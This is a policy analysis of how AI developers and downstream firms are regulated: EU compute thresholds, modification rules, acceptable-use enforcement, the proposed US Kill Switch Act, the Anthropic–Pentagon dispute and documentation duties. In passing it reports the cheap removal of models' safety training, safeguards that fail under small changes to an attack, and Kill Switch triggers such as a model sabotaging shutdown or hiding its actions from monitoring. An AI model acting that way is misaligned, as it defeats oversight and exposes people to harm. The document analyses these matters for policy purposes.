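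The Commission chose training compute because it combines a model's parameter count and its number of training examples in one figure. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, so it allows exceptions. The general-purpose rules do not cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, but they can cover an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23.

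The lower threshold covers many more models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, had found at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI lists 33 above 10^25, though its list ends around mid-2025.

That number is growing because the threshold has stayed the same while training runs have got larger. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold amount of compute, and training xAI's later Grok-3 about 46 times. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so, though it had listed a review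 of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far its training compute exceeds 10^25. The provider cannot use its safeguards to argue for an exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the extra duties. Those duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

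The system depends heavily on developers' own calculations of compute. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it reaches the higher threshold or knows that it will. Outsiders can check the figure only roughly. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method wrongly placed the model above the threshold, estimating 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

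### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* and other law firms' client guides explain.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat a downstream firm as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

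Suppose a developer trained a model on ten trillion words of text using 10^25 operations, which puts the one-third threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. The CV-screening firm then fine-tunes the model on ten million CVs of a thousand words each, or ten billion words in all. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, and the number of parameters is the same, so the firm uses about a thousandth of the original compute, or 10^22 operations. The threshold is about 330 times higher, so the firm would need about 3.3 billion CVs to reach it.

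If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead, which is a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Epoch AI's figures for some older models show how much difference the substitution can make.

| Original model | Training compute | One-third line | Line if the compute is unknown |
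|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its customers more likely to count as providers. For Grok-3 the substitute line is 46 times lower than the ordinary one. (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) presents the substitute figures as the general rule, which they are not.)

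The Commission set its ordinary threshold relative to the compute used to train the original model, because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. But this means that the more compute a model was trained with, the more a firm can use to modify it without crossing the threshold. A firm could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations to modify Grok-3, which is more than California's threshold for a frontier model, and stay below the European threshold.

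The European Commission expects few firms to cross the compute threshold. It tells businesses that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission doubts that the original provider could have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

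The rule applies only to parties other than the original developer. If the original developer keeps training the model after release, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, with the same continuing duties. This avoids the problem in the American draft bill, under which each weekly update might have counted as a new model. The developer may also count as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, because control of the weights is an important factor.

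### Small changes with large effects

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the consequences. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says that downstream firms can increase risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream firm might undo that training. The paper cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, and others in which fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

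The Commission could still treat someone who removed those refusals as a provider, because its test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. But its advice to businesses mentions no other way to become a provider, so a firm that used a thousandth of the original compute would have good reason to think it was exempt.

The screening firm could train an adapter that marks down applicants with career breaks and stay far below the compute threshold. The EU's rules for AI systems might still apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a firm whose modification makes a system high-risk may become the provider of that system. But a provider's duties for hiring systems have not started yet, and a regulator of models would not usually enforce them.

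Some changes involve no training, such as connecting a database of past hires or letting the software reject applicants automatically. These changes add nothing to training compute, even if they greatly affect applicants.

### When the developer excludes Europe

A firm can also become a model's provider without changing the model. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies its model to a screening firm, also outside the EU, which sells a product containing the model to a retail chain in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, that sale puts the model on the EU market, and the developer is normally its provider. But the screening firm becomes the provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU.

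The Commission's aim is to ensure that somebody answers for every general-purpose model in use in the EU. The result can be harsh. A firm that spends 10^22 operations on fine-tuning usually has no duties as a model provider, while a firm that spends none may have to document a training run it never saw. The limit on modifiers' duties would probably not help it, because that limit covers only the modification and this firm has made none. The regulator also ends up questioning a firm that knows much less about the model than its developer does. (Whether developers will use such exclusions to avoid the rules is a separate question.)

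If the developer instead supplies the model to a screening firm on the EU market, the developer is the provider from the start. An employer that trains its own general-purpose model may also be a provider, even if it never sells the model. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use affects the rights of people in the EU, and screening them for jobs probably would.

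### Capabilities that training compute does not measure

Even a perfect count of training operations would miss much of what a finished system can do. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. The three main sources they describe are more computation each time the model runs, software and tools around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data.

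Longer computation improved the results of both a small model and a large one without a new training run. Qwen3-4B, the small model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that repeatedly combines several of the model's own attempts at a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, the large one, beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

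The software around a model can matter just as much. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Outside developers have built similar tools on models they did not train. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group carried out cyber espionage with a complex system it had built around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Once somebody knows how to build such a system, others can copy the design freely, even if the model stays on its developer's servers.

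Restricted assets are harder to assess. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by a thousand would have. A government that combined a model with secret data on software flaws might see a large gain in performance that the developer could not have tested for, but few organisations hold such data.

The underlying model still limits what any of these additions can achieve, and many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, and they also think most products built on models add nothing dangerous. They worry that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with the help of tools and extra computation. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing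 responsibility with downstream firms, though the paper's proposals would add to model-level rules rather than replace them.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how extra computation at the time of use could undermine a threshold based on training. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Under EU law, the first model would be ten times above the systemic-risk line and the second ten times below it, although users could get the same help from both. The second model's developer would spend less on training and more each time somebody used the model. Ansari found that the thresholds in the AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the emerging British rules all leave out the computation used to run a model.

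Ansari proposes regulating computation at the time of use instead. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor it, verify it or enforce limits on it, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also assumes a fairly cooperative deployer, and considers none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state. A simple threshold on computation at the time of use would also be flawed, because a popular assistant that drafts millions of emails could use far more than one long attempt to break into a bank.

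The AI Act partly allows for these gains. The European Commission can place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 training operations in the systemic-risk tier, and says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But that decision gives new duties to the model's provider, not to a downstream firm that supplied the tools.

### Whether to regulate downstream firms directly

Williams and colleagues compare three responses to the risks that downstream firms create. Their definition of a downstream developer includes firms that fine-tune a model and firms that build software around one, so it covers far more firms than the one-third rule does.

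A government could put duties directly on the firms that modify a model, such as testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. But those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and many lack the access or information to find the risks they have created. The burden would fall most heavily on small firms. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties, ideally to firms likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Those firms are hard to identify before they have tested anything. A compute threshold would be easy to apply, but it would miss someone who removed a model's refusals using little compute.

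Regulators could also act through the original developer, for example by making it add safeguards or restrict certain modifications. These developers generally have the money and staff to comply. However, they can't predict every modification, and fear of the regulator may lead them to forbid useful ones. If their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no power over the firm that got past them. The approach is also weaker for open-weight models.

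The lightest option is to add no new rules, publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, which lets people sue for harm, applies to modifiers. This keeps the regulator's task small and may be enough for the CV-screening firm, which has a reputation to protect and customers who are already subject to discrimination law. But it would do little about someone who removed a model's safeguards on purpose, and a lawsuit after a major attack would come too late to prevent the damage.

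Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start by issuing guidance and including modification risks in the rules for original developers. Governments should then monitor the downstream market and impose duties directly on firms that modify models only where those firms can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for hosted models, because their developers can restrict fine-tuning. Original developers have the least control over how open-weight models are modified, so the case for direct duties is stronger there, even though those duties would be harder to enforce.

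Goemans and colleagues would also focus on a minority of downstream firms. They suggest that a firm selling a coding assistant or general agent much more capable than its underlying model should take some responsibility for testing and safeguards. They admit that it would be difficult to pick out such firms from the huge number of system builders.

### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of these problems by regulating frontier developers as companies rather than focusing on individual models. A law can identify such companies by their revenue or their spending on AI. Goemans and colleagues see a particular advantage for non-model gains, because a rule about a company's procedures could require an extra review whenever the company gave a model more time to reason or connected it to powerful new tools, even if the company had trained nothing new.

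The two kinds of threshold would treat some cases quite differently.

| Case | 10^25 training operations | Company revenue or AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, model trained with 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Large developer, model trained with 10^24 that reasons for much longer | Not presumed to pose systemic risk | Covered |
| Developer with little revenue, model trained with 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Outside a revenue test; a spending test might cover it |
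| Large software firm, powerful agent built on another company's model | Usually outside | Covered if the law includes firms that build systems |
| Individual who removes an open-weight model's safeguards | Outside | Outside |

Revenue is also a weak measure of danger. A company may earn billions from a harmless product while a small competitor releases a much riskier one. Goemans and colleagues warn that company-level rules can turn into box-ticking, and that licences or other entry requirements may protect established firms from competition.

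The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by using a training threshold to determine which developers it covers and their revenue and spending to determine how much they have to do. It therefore keeps the weakness of a training threshold, since a software company with billions in revenue would not be covered if it built its agents entirely on other companies' models.

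## Control after release through hosting, monitoring and terms of use

A regulator of models can still influence the CV-screening firm through the developer that supplies its model. If the law holds the developer responsible for what customers do with the model, the developer may impose limits that the regulator could not impose itself. The developer's main tool is an acceptable-use policy, a contractual list of prohibited uses. It can support the policy with filters and other technical safeguards, and cut off access for customers who break it.

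### From a legal duty to a customer's conduct

A law requiring developers to stop customers from using their models for unlawful discrimination would help a job applicant only if several conditions were met.

| Step | In the CV example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The law tells the developer to act against discriminatory use | The law requires a written policy but no enforcement |
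| Policy or safeguard | The developer's terms forbid biased screening | The terms are vague, or bind the screening firm but not the retail chain |
| Detection | The developer notices that the product marks down applicants of one race | It sees CVs and scores, but not the applicants' race or the final decisions |
| Warning or loss of access | The developer threatens to close the firm's account | It does not want to lose the customer, or to cut off every employer that uses the product |
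| Change in conduct | The firm corrects its scoring | The firm moves to another model |

Losses at each step of enforcement add up. Suppose 100 screening firms break the policy. The developer notices 40 of them and acts against 30, but 10 of those switch to a different model and carry on. Only 20 firms change what they do. Heavier penalties might persuade the developer to act against all 40, but they wouldn't affect the 60 it never noticed unless it also monitored more closely.

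Harm is especially hard to detect in hiring. A request for malware contains much of the evidence that something is wrong, but a biased shortlist looks normal until someone compares the results for thousands of applicants. Monitoring therefore works much better for harms that show up in requests or an account's history than for harms that depend on what an employer does with a score.

### What the law asks of developers

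In the EU, developers must disclose their acceptable-use policies, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found that the AI Act does not require them to enforce those policies or to prohibit any particular use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further and require providers to act against illegal use by issuing warnings, limiting functions or ending the service.

The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap for the most powerful models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers agree to do when they sign its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models fall into the systemic-risk tier.

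A developer that signs must assess its model's systemic risks before release. If it finds them unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filters, staged access and training the model to refuse certain requests. Staged access might mean starting with vetted users or holding back the weights at first.

The developer must also keep monitoring the model after release, for example by collecting users' feedback, keeping logs that protect privacy, and gathering information about breaches of its use restrictions. If a serious incident or a failing safeguard suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must review its safety framework, which describes how it manages risk. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework and every update, so it can compare the developer's promises with the answers the developer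 gives to later questions.

These commitments leave the developer a lot of choice about which safeguards to use. They are much better suited to filtering out help with biological weapons than to banning one firm's unfair hiring product, which is unlikely to create a systemic risk.

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act focuses on the ability to cut off access. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover companies that operate an AI system, offer it to outsiders as a hosted service or through a programming interface, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would apply only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million.

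Such a company would have to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, end a user's access, block suspicious accounts, disable a single capability or shut the model down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

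The events that would justify an order mostly involve a model's behaviour rather than a customer's. Examples include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If a criminal used an obedient model for an attack, the department might not be able to issue an order. But a developer that can block a runaway agent's account can also block a criminal's, so the duty to build these controls could affect customers even if the department never issued an order.

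Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would do only the minimum the government required instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is a good argument against relying on emergency orders, but a weaker one against making companies build the controls, which they could use without an order. The more selective controls would probably add the most, since in June Anthropic could already switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone but could not exclude only foreign users.

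### What the policies forbid

Klyman compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and identified 127 kinds of forbidden use. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Discrimination appeared in 21, but weapons and surveillance appeared in only seven each. Anthropic's policy listed 69 forbidden uses and the start-up Writer's listed 14. A firm's choice of model supplier therefore partly determined what it was allowed to do, even if no law distinguished between the suppliers.

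Companies have since revised their policies, so the counts are out of date, but Klyman's concerns about how developers write and enforce these policies are less dated. Developers alone decide what is acceptable, and in 2024 they rarely explained how they enforced their rules. Some also used their policies to keep out competitors or particular industries, which may protect the developer's business more than the public. Strict enforcement can also shut out safety researchers and block useful work.

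It is also doubtful whether developers could enforce many of these terms in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights or most of its outputs, which would leave the developer with little to license. A breach-of-contract claim might also fail, because federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims. They found that developers had suspended accounts but had not sued anyone for damages or an injunction over these terms.

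That matters less for a hosted model, because a developer can close an account without going to court. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users who broke its policies. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many networks OpenAI missed. A developer that bans more accounts may be looking harder, or may have more abusive customers.

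Monitoring let Anthropic close accounts used in a 2025 espionage campaign built around Claude Code, but only after some of the harm had happened. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed accounts over the next ten days as it worked out the extent of the operation. By then the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

Closing an account does not always end access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities and train their own models, in breach of its terms. Banning one account does little to stop a customer willing to open thousands. The CV-screening firm would find it much harder to evade a ban this way, because it sells under its own name and has contracts to honour.

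A company can also have a policy for years without a safeguard that enforces it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports on tests in which Vals, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked leading models to help autonomous weapons identify targets in simulated battles. The models rarely refused, and no safety classifier blocked any request. Anthropic said that such requests clearly broke its rules, but it had not built a filter that recognised them. It called the results unacceptable and said it was developing further safeguards.

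### Hosted models, customer-run copies and open weights

Besides hosting a model or publishing its weights, a developer can supply a closed copy for a customer to run in a protected environment. Anthropic supplies the US military this way.

| After release, can the developer... | Hosted model | Closed copy in the customer's environment | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| see how customers use it? | Usually | Only if the customer allows it | No, unless it also hosts a copy |
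| cut off a user? | Yes | Not directly, though it can refuse to supply new versions | No |
| add a new filter? | Yes | Only if the customer installs it | Only for users who choose to install it |
| rely on its terms? | By closing the account | By suing, or ending the contract | By suing, if it can find the user |

Once people have downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, the developer can no longer control their use of it through hosting and monitoring. The developer can still write an acceptable-use policy, and Klyman counted 12 developers of open models that had one. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which applied Meta's restrictions to them but gave Meta no way to see whether anyone obeyed.

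The Kill Switch Act would not apply to a developer that only published weights, because it covers companies that operate a system for others. If a company published weights and also hosted the model, officials could make it close the hosted service, but every downloaded copy would keep working.

The only remaining controls are those the developer built into the model during training, but people can often remove a model's refusals with little computation, as the experiments on Llama 2 showed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested several safeguards designed to survive retraining and found that small changes to the attack could make them fail.

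Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models trained without certain biological material withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. However, such a model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The method also works only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and not against harms such as biased hiring, which a developer cannot prevent by removing one topic from the training data.

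A regulator that wants lasting control over open-weight models has to act mainly before release, by requiring developers to filter their training data or by delaying publication of the weights. If it blocks a use only on hosted models, customers may just switch to open ones, though how many switch depends partly on how much less capable the open models are.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense was a severe test of this channel because it had other suppliers and legal powers it could use against the developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

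The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for these models was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

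In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

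Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

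The courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery.

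On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on the facts that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

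For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Judge Lin's decision on the first law still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

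Anthropic's restrictions gave it some bargaining power. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with the company and wrote that they were "very close". But the department never accepted the two limits, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Even if the department had accepted them, Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply, because the company could not see what the department did with Claude.

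The dispute also shows that a government may want developers to keep control of their most dangerous models, but not of the models it uses itself. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to disable their models. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael cited the possibility that Anthropic would disable Claude during a military operation as a reason to exclude the company. The bill might not cover a copy in the military's own environment, because Anthropic does not operate that copy.

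The appeals court's reasoning could make technical safeguards riskier for developers that sell to the military, because the majority counted the restrictions built into Claude against Anthropic. A restriction written only into the terms of use might worry such a customer less, but it would do less to prevent the prohibited use.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". No legislature had forbidden the disputed uses as such, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. His objection also has merit beyond this case, because if a few developers supply most of the best models, their contracts could restrict lawful activity across much of the economy without any public debate.

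Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department makes military decisions. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. His reply is strong as long as good alternatives exist, because a supplier that declines one kind of work does not control a customer that can buy from someone else. Judge Lin also accepted that the department could choose any supplier.

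The reply works better for the restriction on weapons than for the one on surveillance. Whether Claude can safely control a weapon is largely a technical question, and the Vals tests support Anthropic's doubts. Claude Opus 5.5 marked a primary school as a military target in 69% of trials in which the researchers described the images as real. Anthropic gave a technical reason for restricting surveillance too, that Claude might collect more information than its user intended. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may be true, though Congress normally decides how to update the law.

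A restriction that lets the developer grant exceptions case by case is much closer to a veto than a fixed exclusion that the customer knows about before it signs. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call the company to ask for an exception in real time. If so, Anthropic would have been judging particular operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

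If a regulator ordered the restriction instead, a public body would have set the limit, which would answer part of Hegseth's objection. The regulator could also then influence customers whom the legislature had not placed under its authority. A screening firm that lost access might have to argue with the developer's support staff, although the regulator made the decision, and might never learn why it lost its account.

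Governments can also use the same method for censorship. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including subversion of state power and "false and harmful information". A law could reduce these dangers by naming the uses that developers must block and by giving customers a right to an explanation and an appeal. Developers would still decide alone about any use that the law did not mention. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two uses, the law did not mention either of them.

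## Documentation, test results and incident reports as influence

A regulator with no authority over employers can still change what they know about the AI they use. If a law makes a developer disclose a model's weaknesses, a CV-screening firm can choose another model, an employer that uses the firm can have someone read more of the CVs, and the authorities that supervise both have evidence they can use.

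Suppose a developer tests its model before release on CVs from qualified applicants. The model wrongly rates 18% of those over 55 as unsuitable, compared with 9% of younger ones. The developer then has figures that an employer would struggle to produce alone. To detect a gap of that size reliably, the employer would need the scores of more than 200 qualified applicants in each age group, and someone would have to judge separately who was qualified.

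### What developers must tell downstream firms

The EU's AI Act gives a model's developer two documentation duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The developer must keep technical documentation, including the model's testing process and results, and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. It must also give firms that intend to build on the model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" and enough information to meet their own duties under the Act.

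The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum that downstream firms must receive. This includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the licence, the number of parameters, instructions for integration, and information on the training data. It does not include test results. The screening firm will therefore learn whether the developer forbids using the model for hiring, but it may not learn the 18% figure.

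The firm has a good argument that it should, because making twice as many errors about older applicants is a limitation in any ordinary sense, especially if the developer advertises its model to recruiters. The developer could reply that it has supplied everything on the list, or that the law protects its test results as a trade secret.

In the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) include a form that developers can use to meet these duties. It specifies who can see each item:

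| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy and intended uses | On request | On request | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and prepared its data | On request | On request | Yes |
| Steps to address bias in the training data | On request | On request | No |
| Reasons for the main training decisions | On request | On request | No |
| Training compute | On request, to two significant figures | On request, as an order of magnitude | No |

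The form has no field for test results, even though Article 53 requires the developer to document them. The row on compute is also awkward for firms that modify models, because they need the original model's compute figure to work out whether they have crossed the EU's one-third threshold.

Developers that sign the chapter agree to give downstream firms further information on request, normally within 14 days, if the firms need it to understand the model's relevant limitations or to comply with the Act. A firm could use this to ask whether the developer has tested the model on older applicants, but will probably not ask if it has never considered age bias.

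If the screening firm uses an open-weight model, it may have no right to any of this, because the documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Complaints and requests between authorities

If the developer refuses to answer, the screening firm can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the firm to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough detail for officials to assess the alleged breach. The complaint must concern the rules for models, so the firm could complain that the developer withheld information about a limitation, but not simply that the model is biased.

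The firm must also identify itself. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a developer that had recently refused one customer's questions might guess who had complained. That customer's only product may depend on the developer. Rejected applicants cannot use this channel. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate complaints tool open to individuals, but that tool covers only the AI systems the Office supervises.

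National authorities have a stronger route to the information. Under Article 75(3), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act* reproduces, an authority that is investigating the screening product can proceed as follows:

1. The authority first makes all appropriate efforts to get the information about the model itself.
2. If it still cannot finish its investigation without that information, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
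3. The Office supplies whatever it considers relevant to whether the product complies with the Act, within 30 days.

This lets a regulator of models help a regulator of uses without either gaining new authority over companies. But the Office decides what is relevant, and its staff may know less about hiring than the authority that asked. The procedure also covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of little use for hiring products until the duties for those products begin in December 2027.

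The authority must keep what it learns confidential, so it cannot simply publish the 18% figure or send it to a rejected applicant. It may be able to share the figure with the public body that enforces discrimination law. The European Union's 2026 amendments let such bodies request any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act if they need it for their work. They must send the request through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for the material where necessary.

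Incident reports follow a less direct path. If one company makes both the model and the screening product, it will have to report serious incidents involving the product to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so age discrimination could qualify. The Office must then pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the provider is in Ireland and the retail chain is in France, that is the Irish authority, although the French one supervises the chain. (The American states' incident reports, which concern catastrophic risks, would not cover the problem.)

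### How knowledge creates legal exposure

The developer does not have to tell the retail chain anything, since the chain only uses the finished product. From December 2027, the screening firm, as the provider of a high-risk system, must give deployers such as the chain instructions that cover, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Until then, the chain may learn about the gap only if it asks or if its contract requires the firm to disclose it.

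Once the chain has the error rate, ignoring it becomes riskier. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A dated document showing that the chain knew the error rate would make it hard for the chain to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Developers that sign the code's transparency chapter must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after releasing a model, which could help a court establish what a developer knew at the time.

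Foreseeability matters less in a discrimination claim. EU law can hold an employer liable for a neutral-looking practice that puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage, even if the employer did not know about the disadvantage, unless the employer can justify the practice. The error rate would still be valuable evidence, because if an applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

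The applicant's main difficulty is getting those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as one sign of discrimination. An applicant who suspects age bias might therefore have to rely on an equality body or a trade union to find the developer's test.

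An insurer could act before anyone sues. When the retail chain renews its cover against employment claims, the insurer might ask whether the chain uses AI to rank applicants and how the product's results differ by age. If the chain conceals the 18% figure, it could lose its cover. If it discloses the figure, the insurer might charge more or require a person to read the CVs of rejected applicants, a condition that the AI Office could not impose on the chain. But insurers care about the claims they expect to pay, and applicants who never learn why they were rejected rarely make claims.

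### Product liability after 9 December 2026

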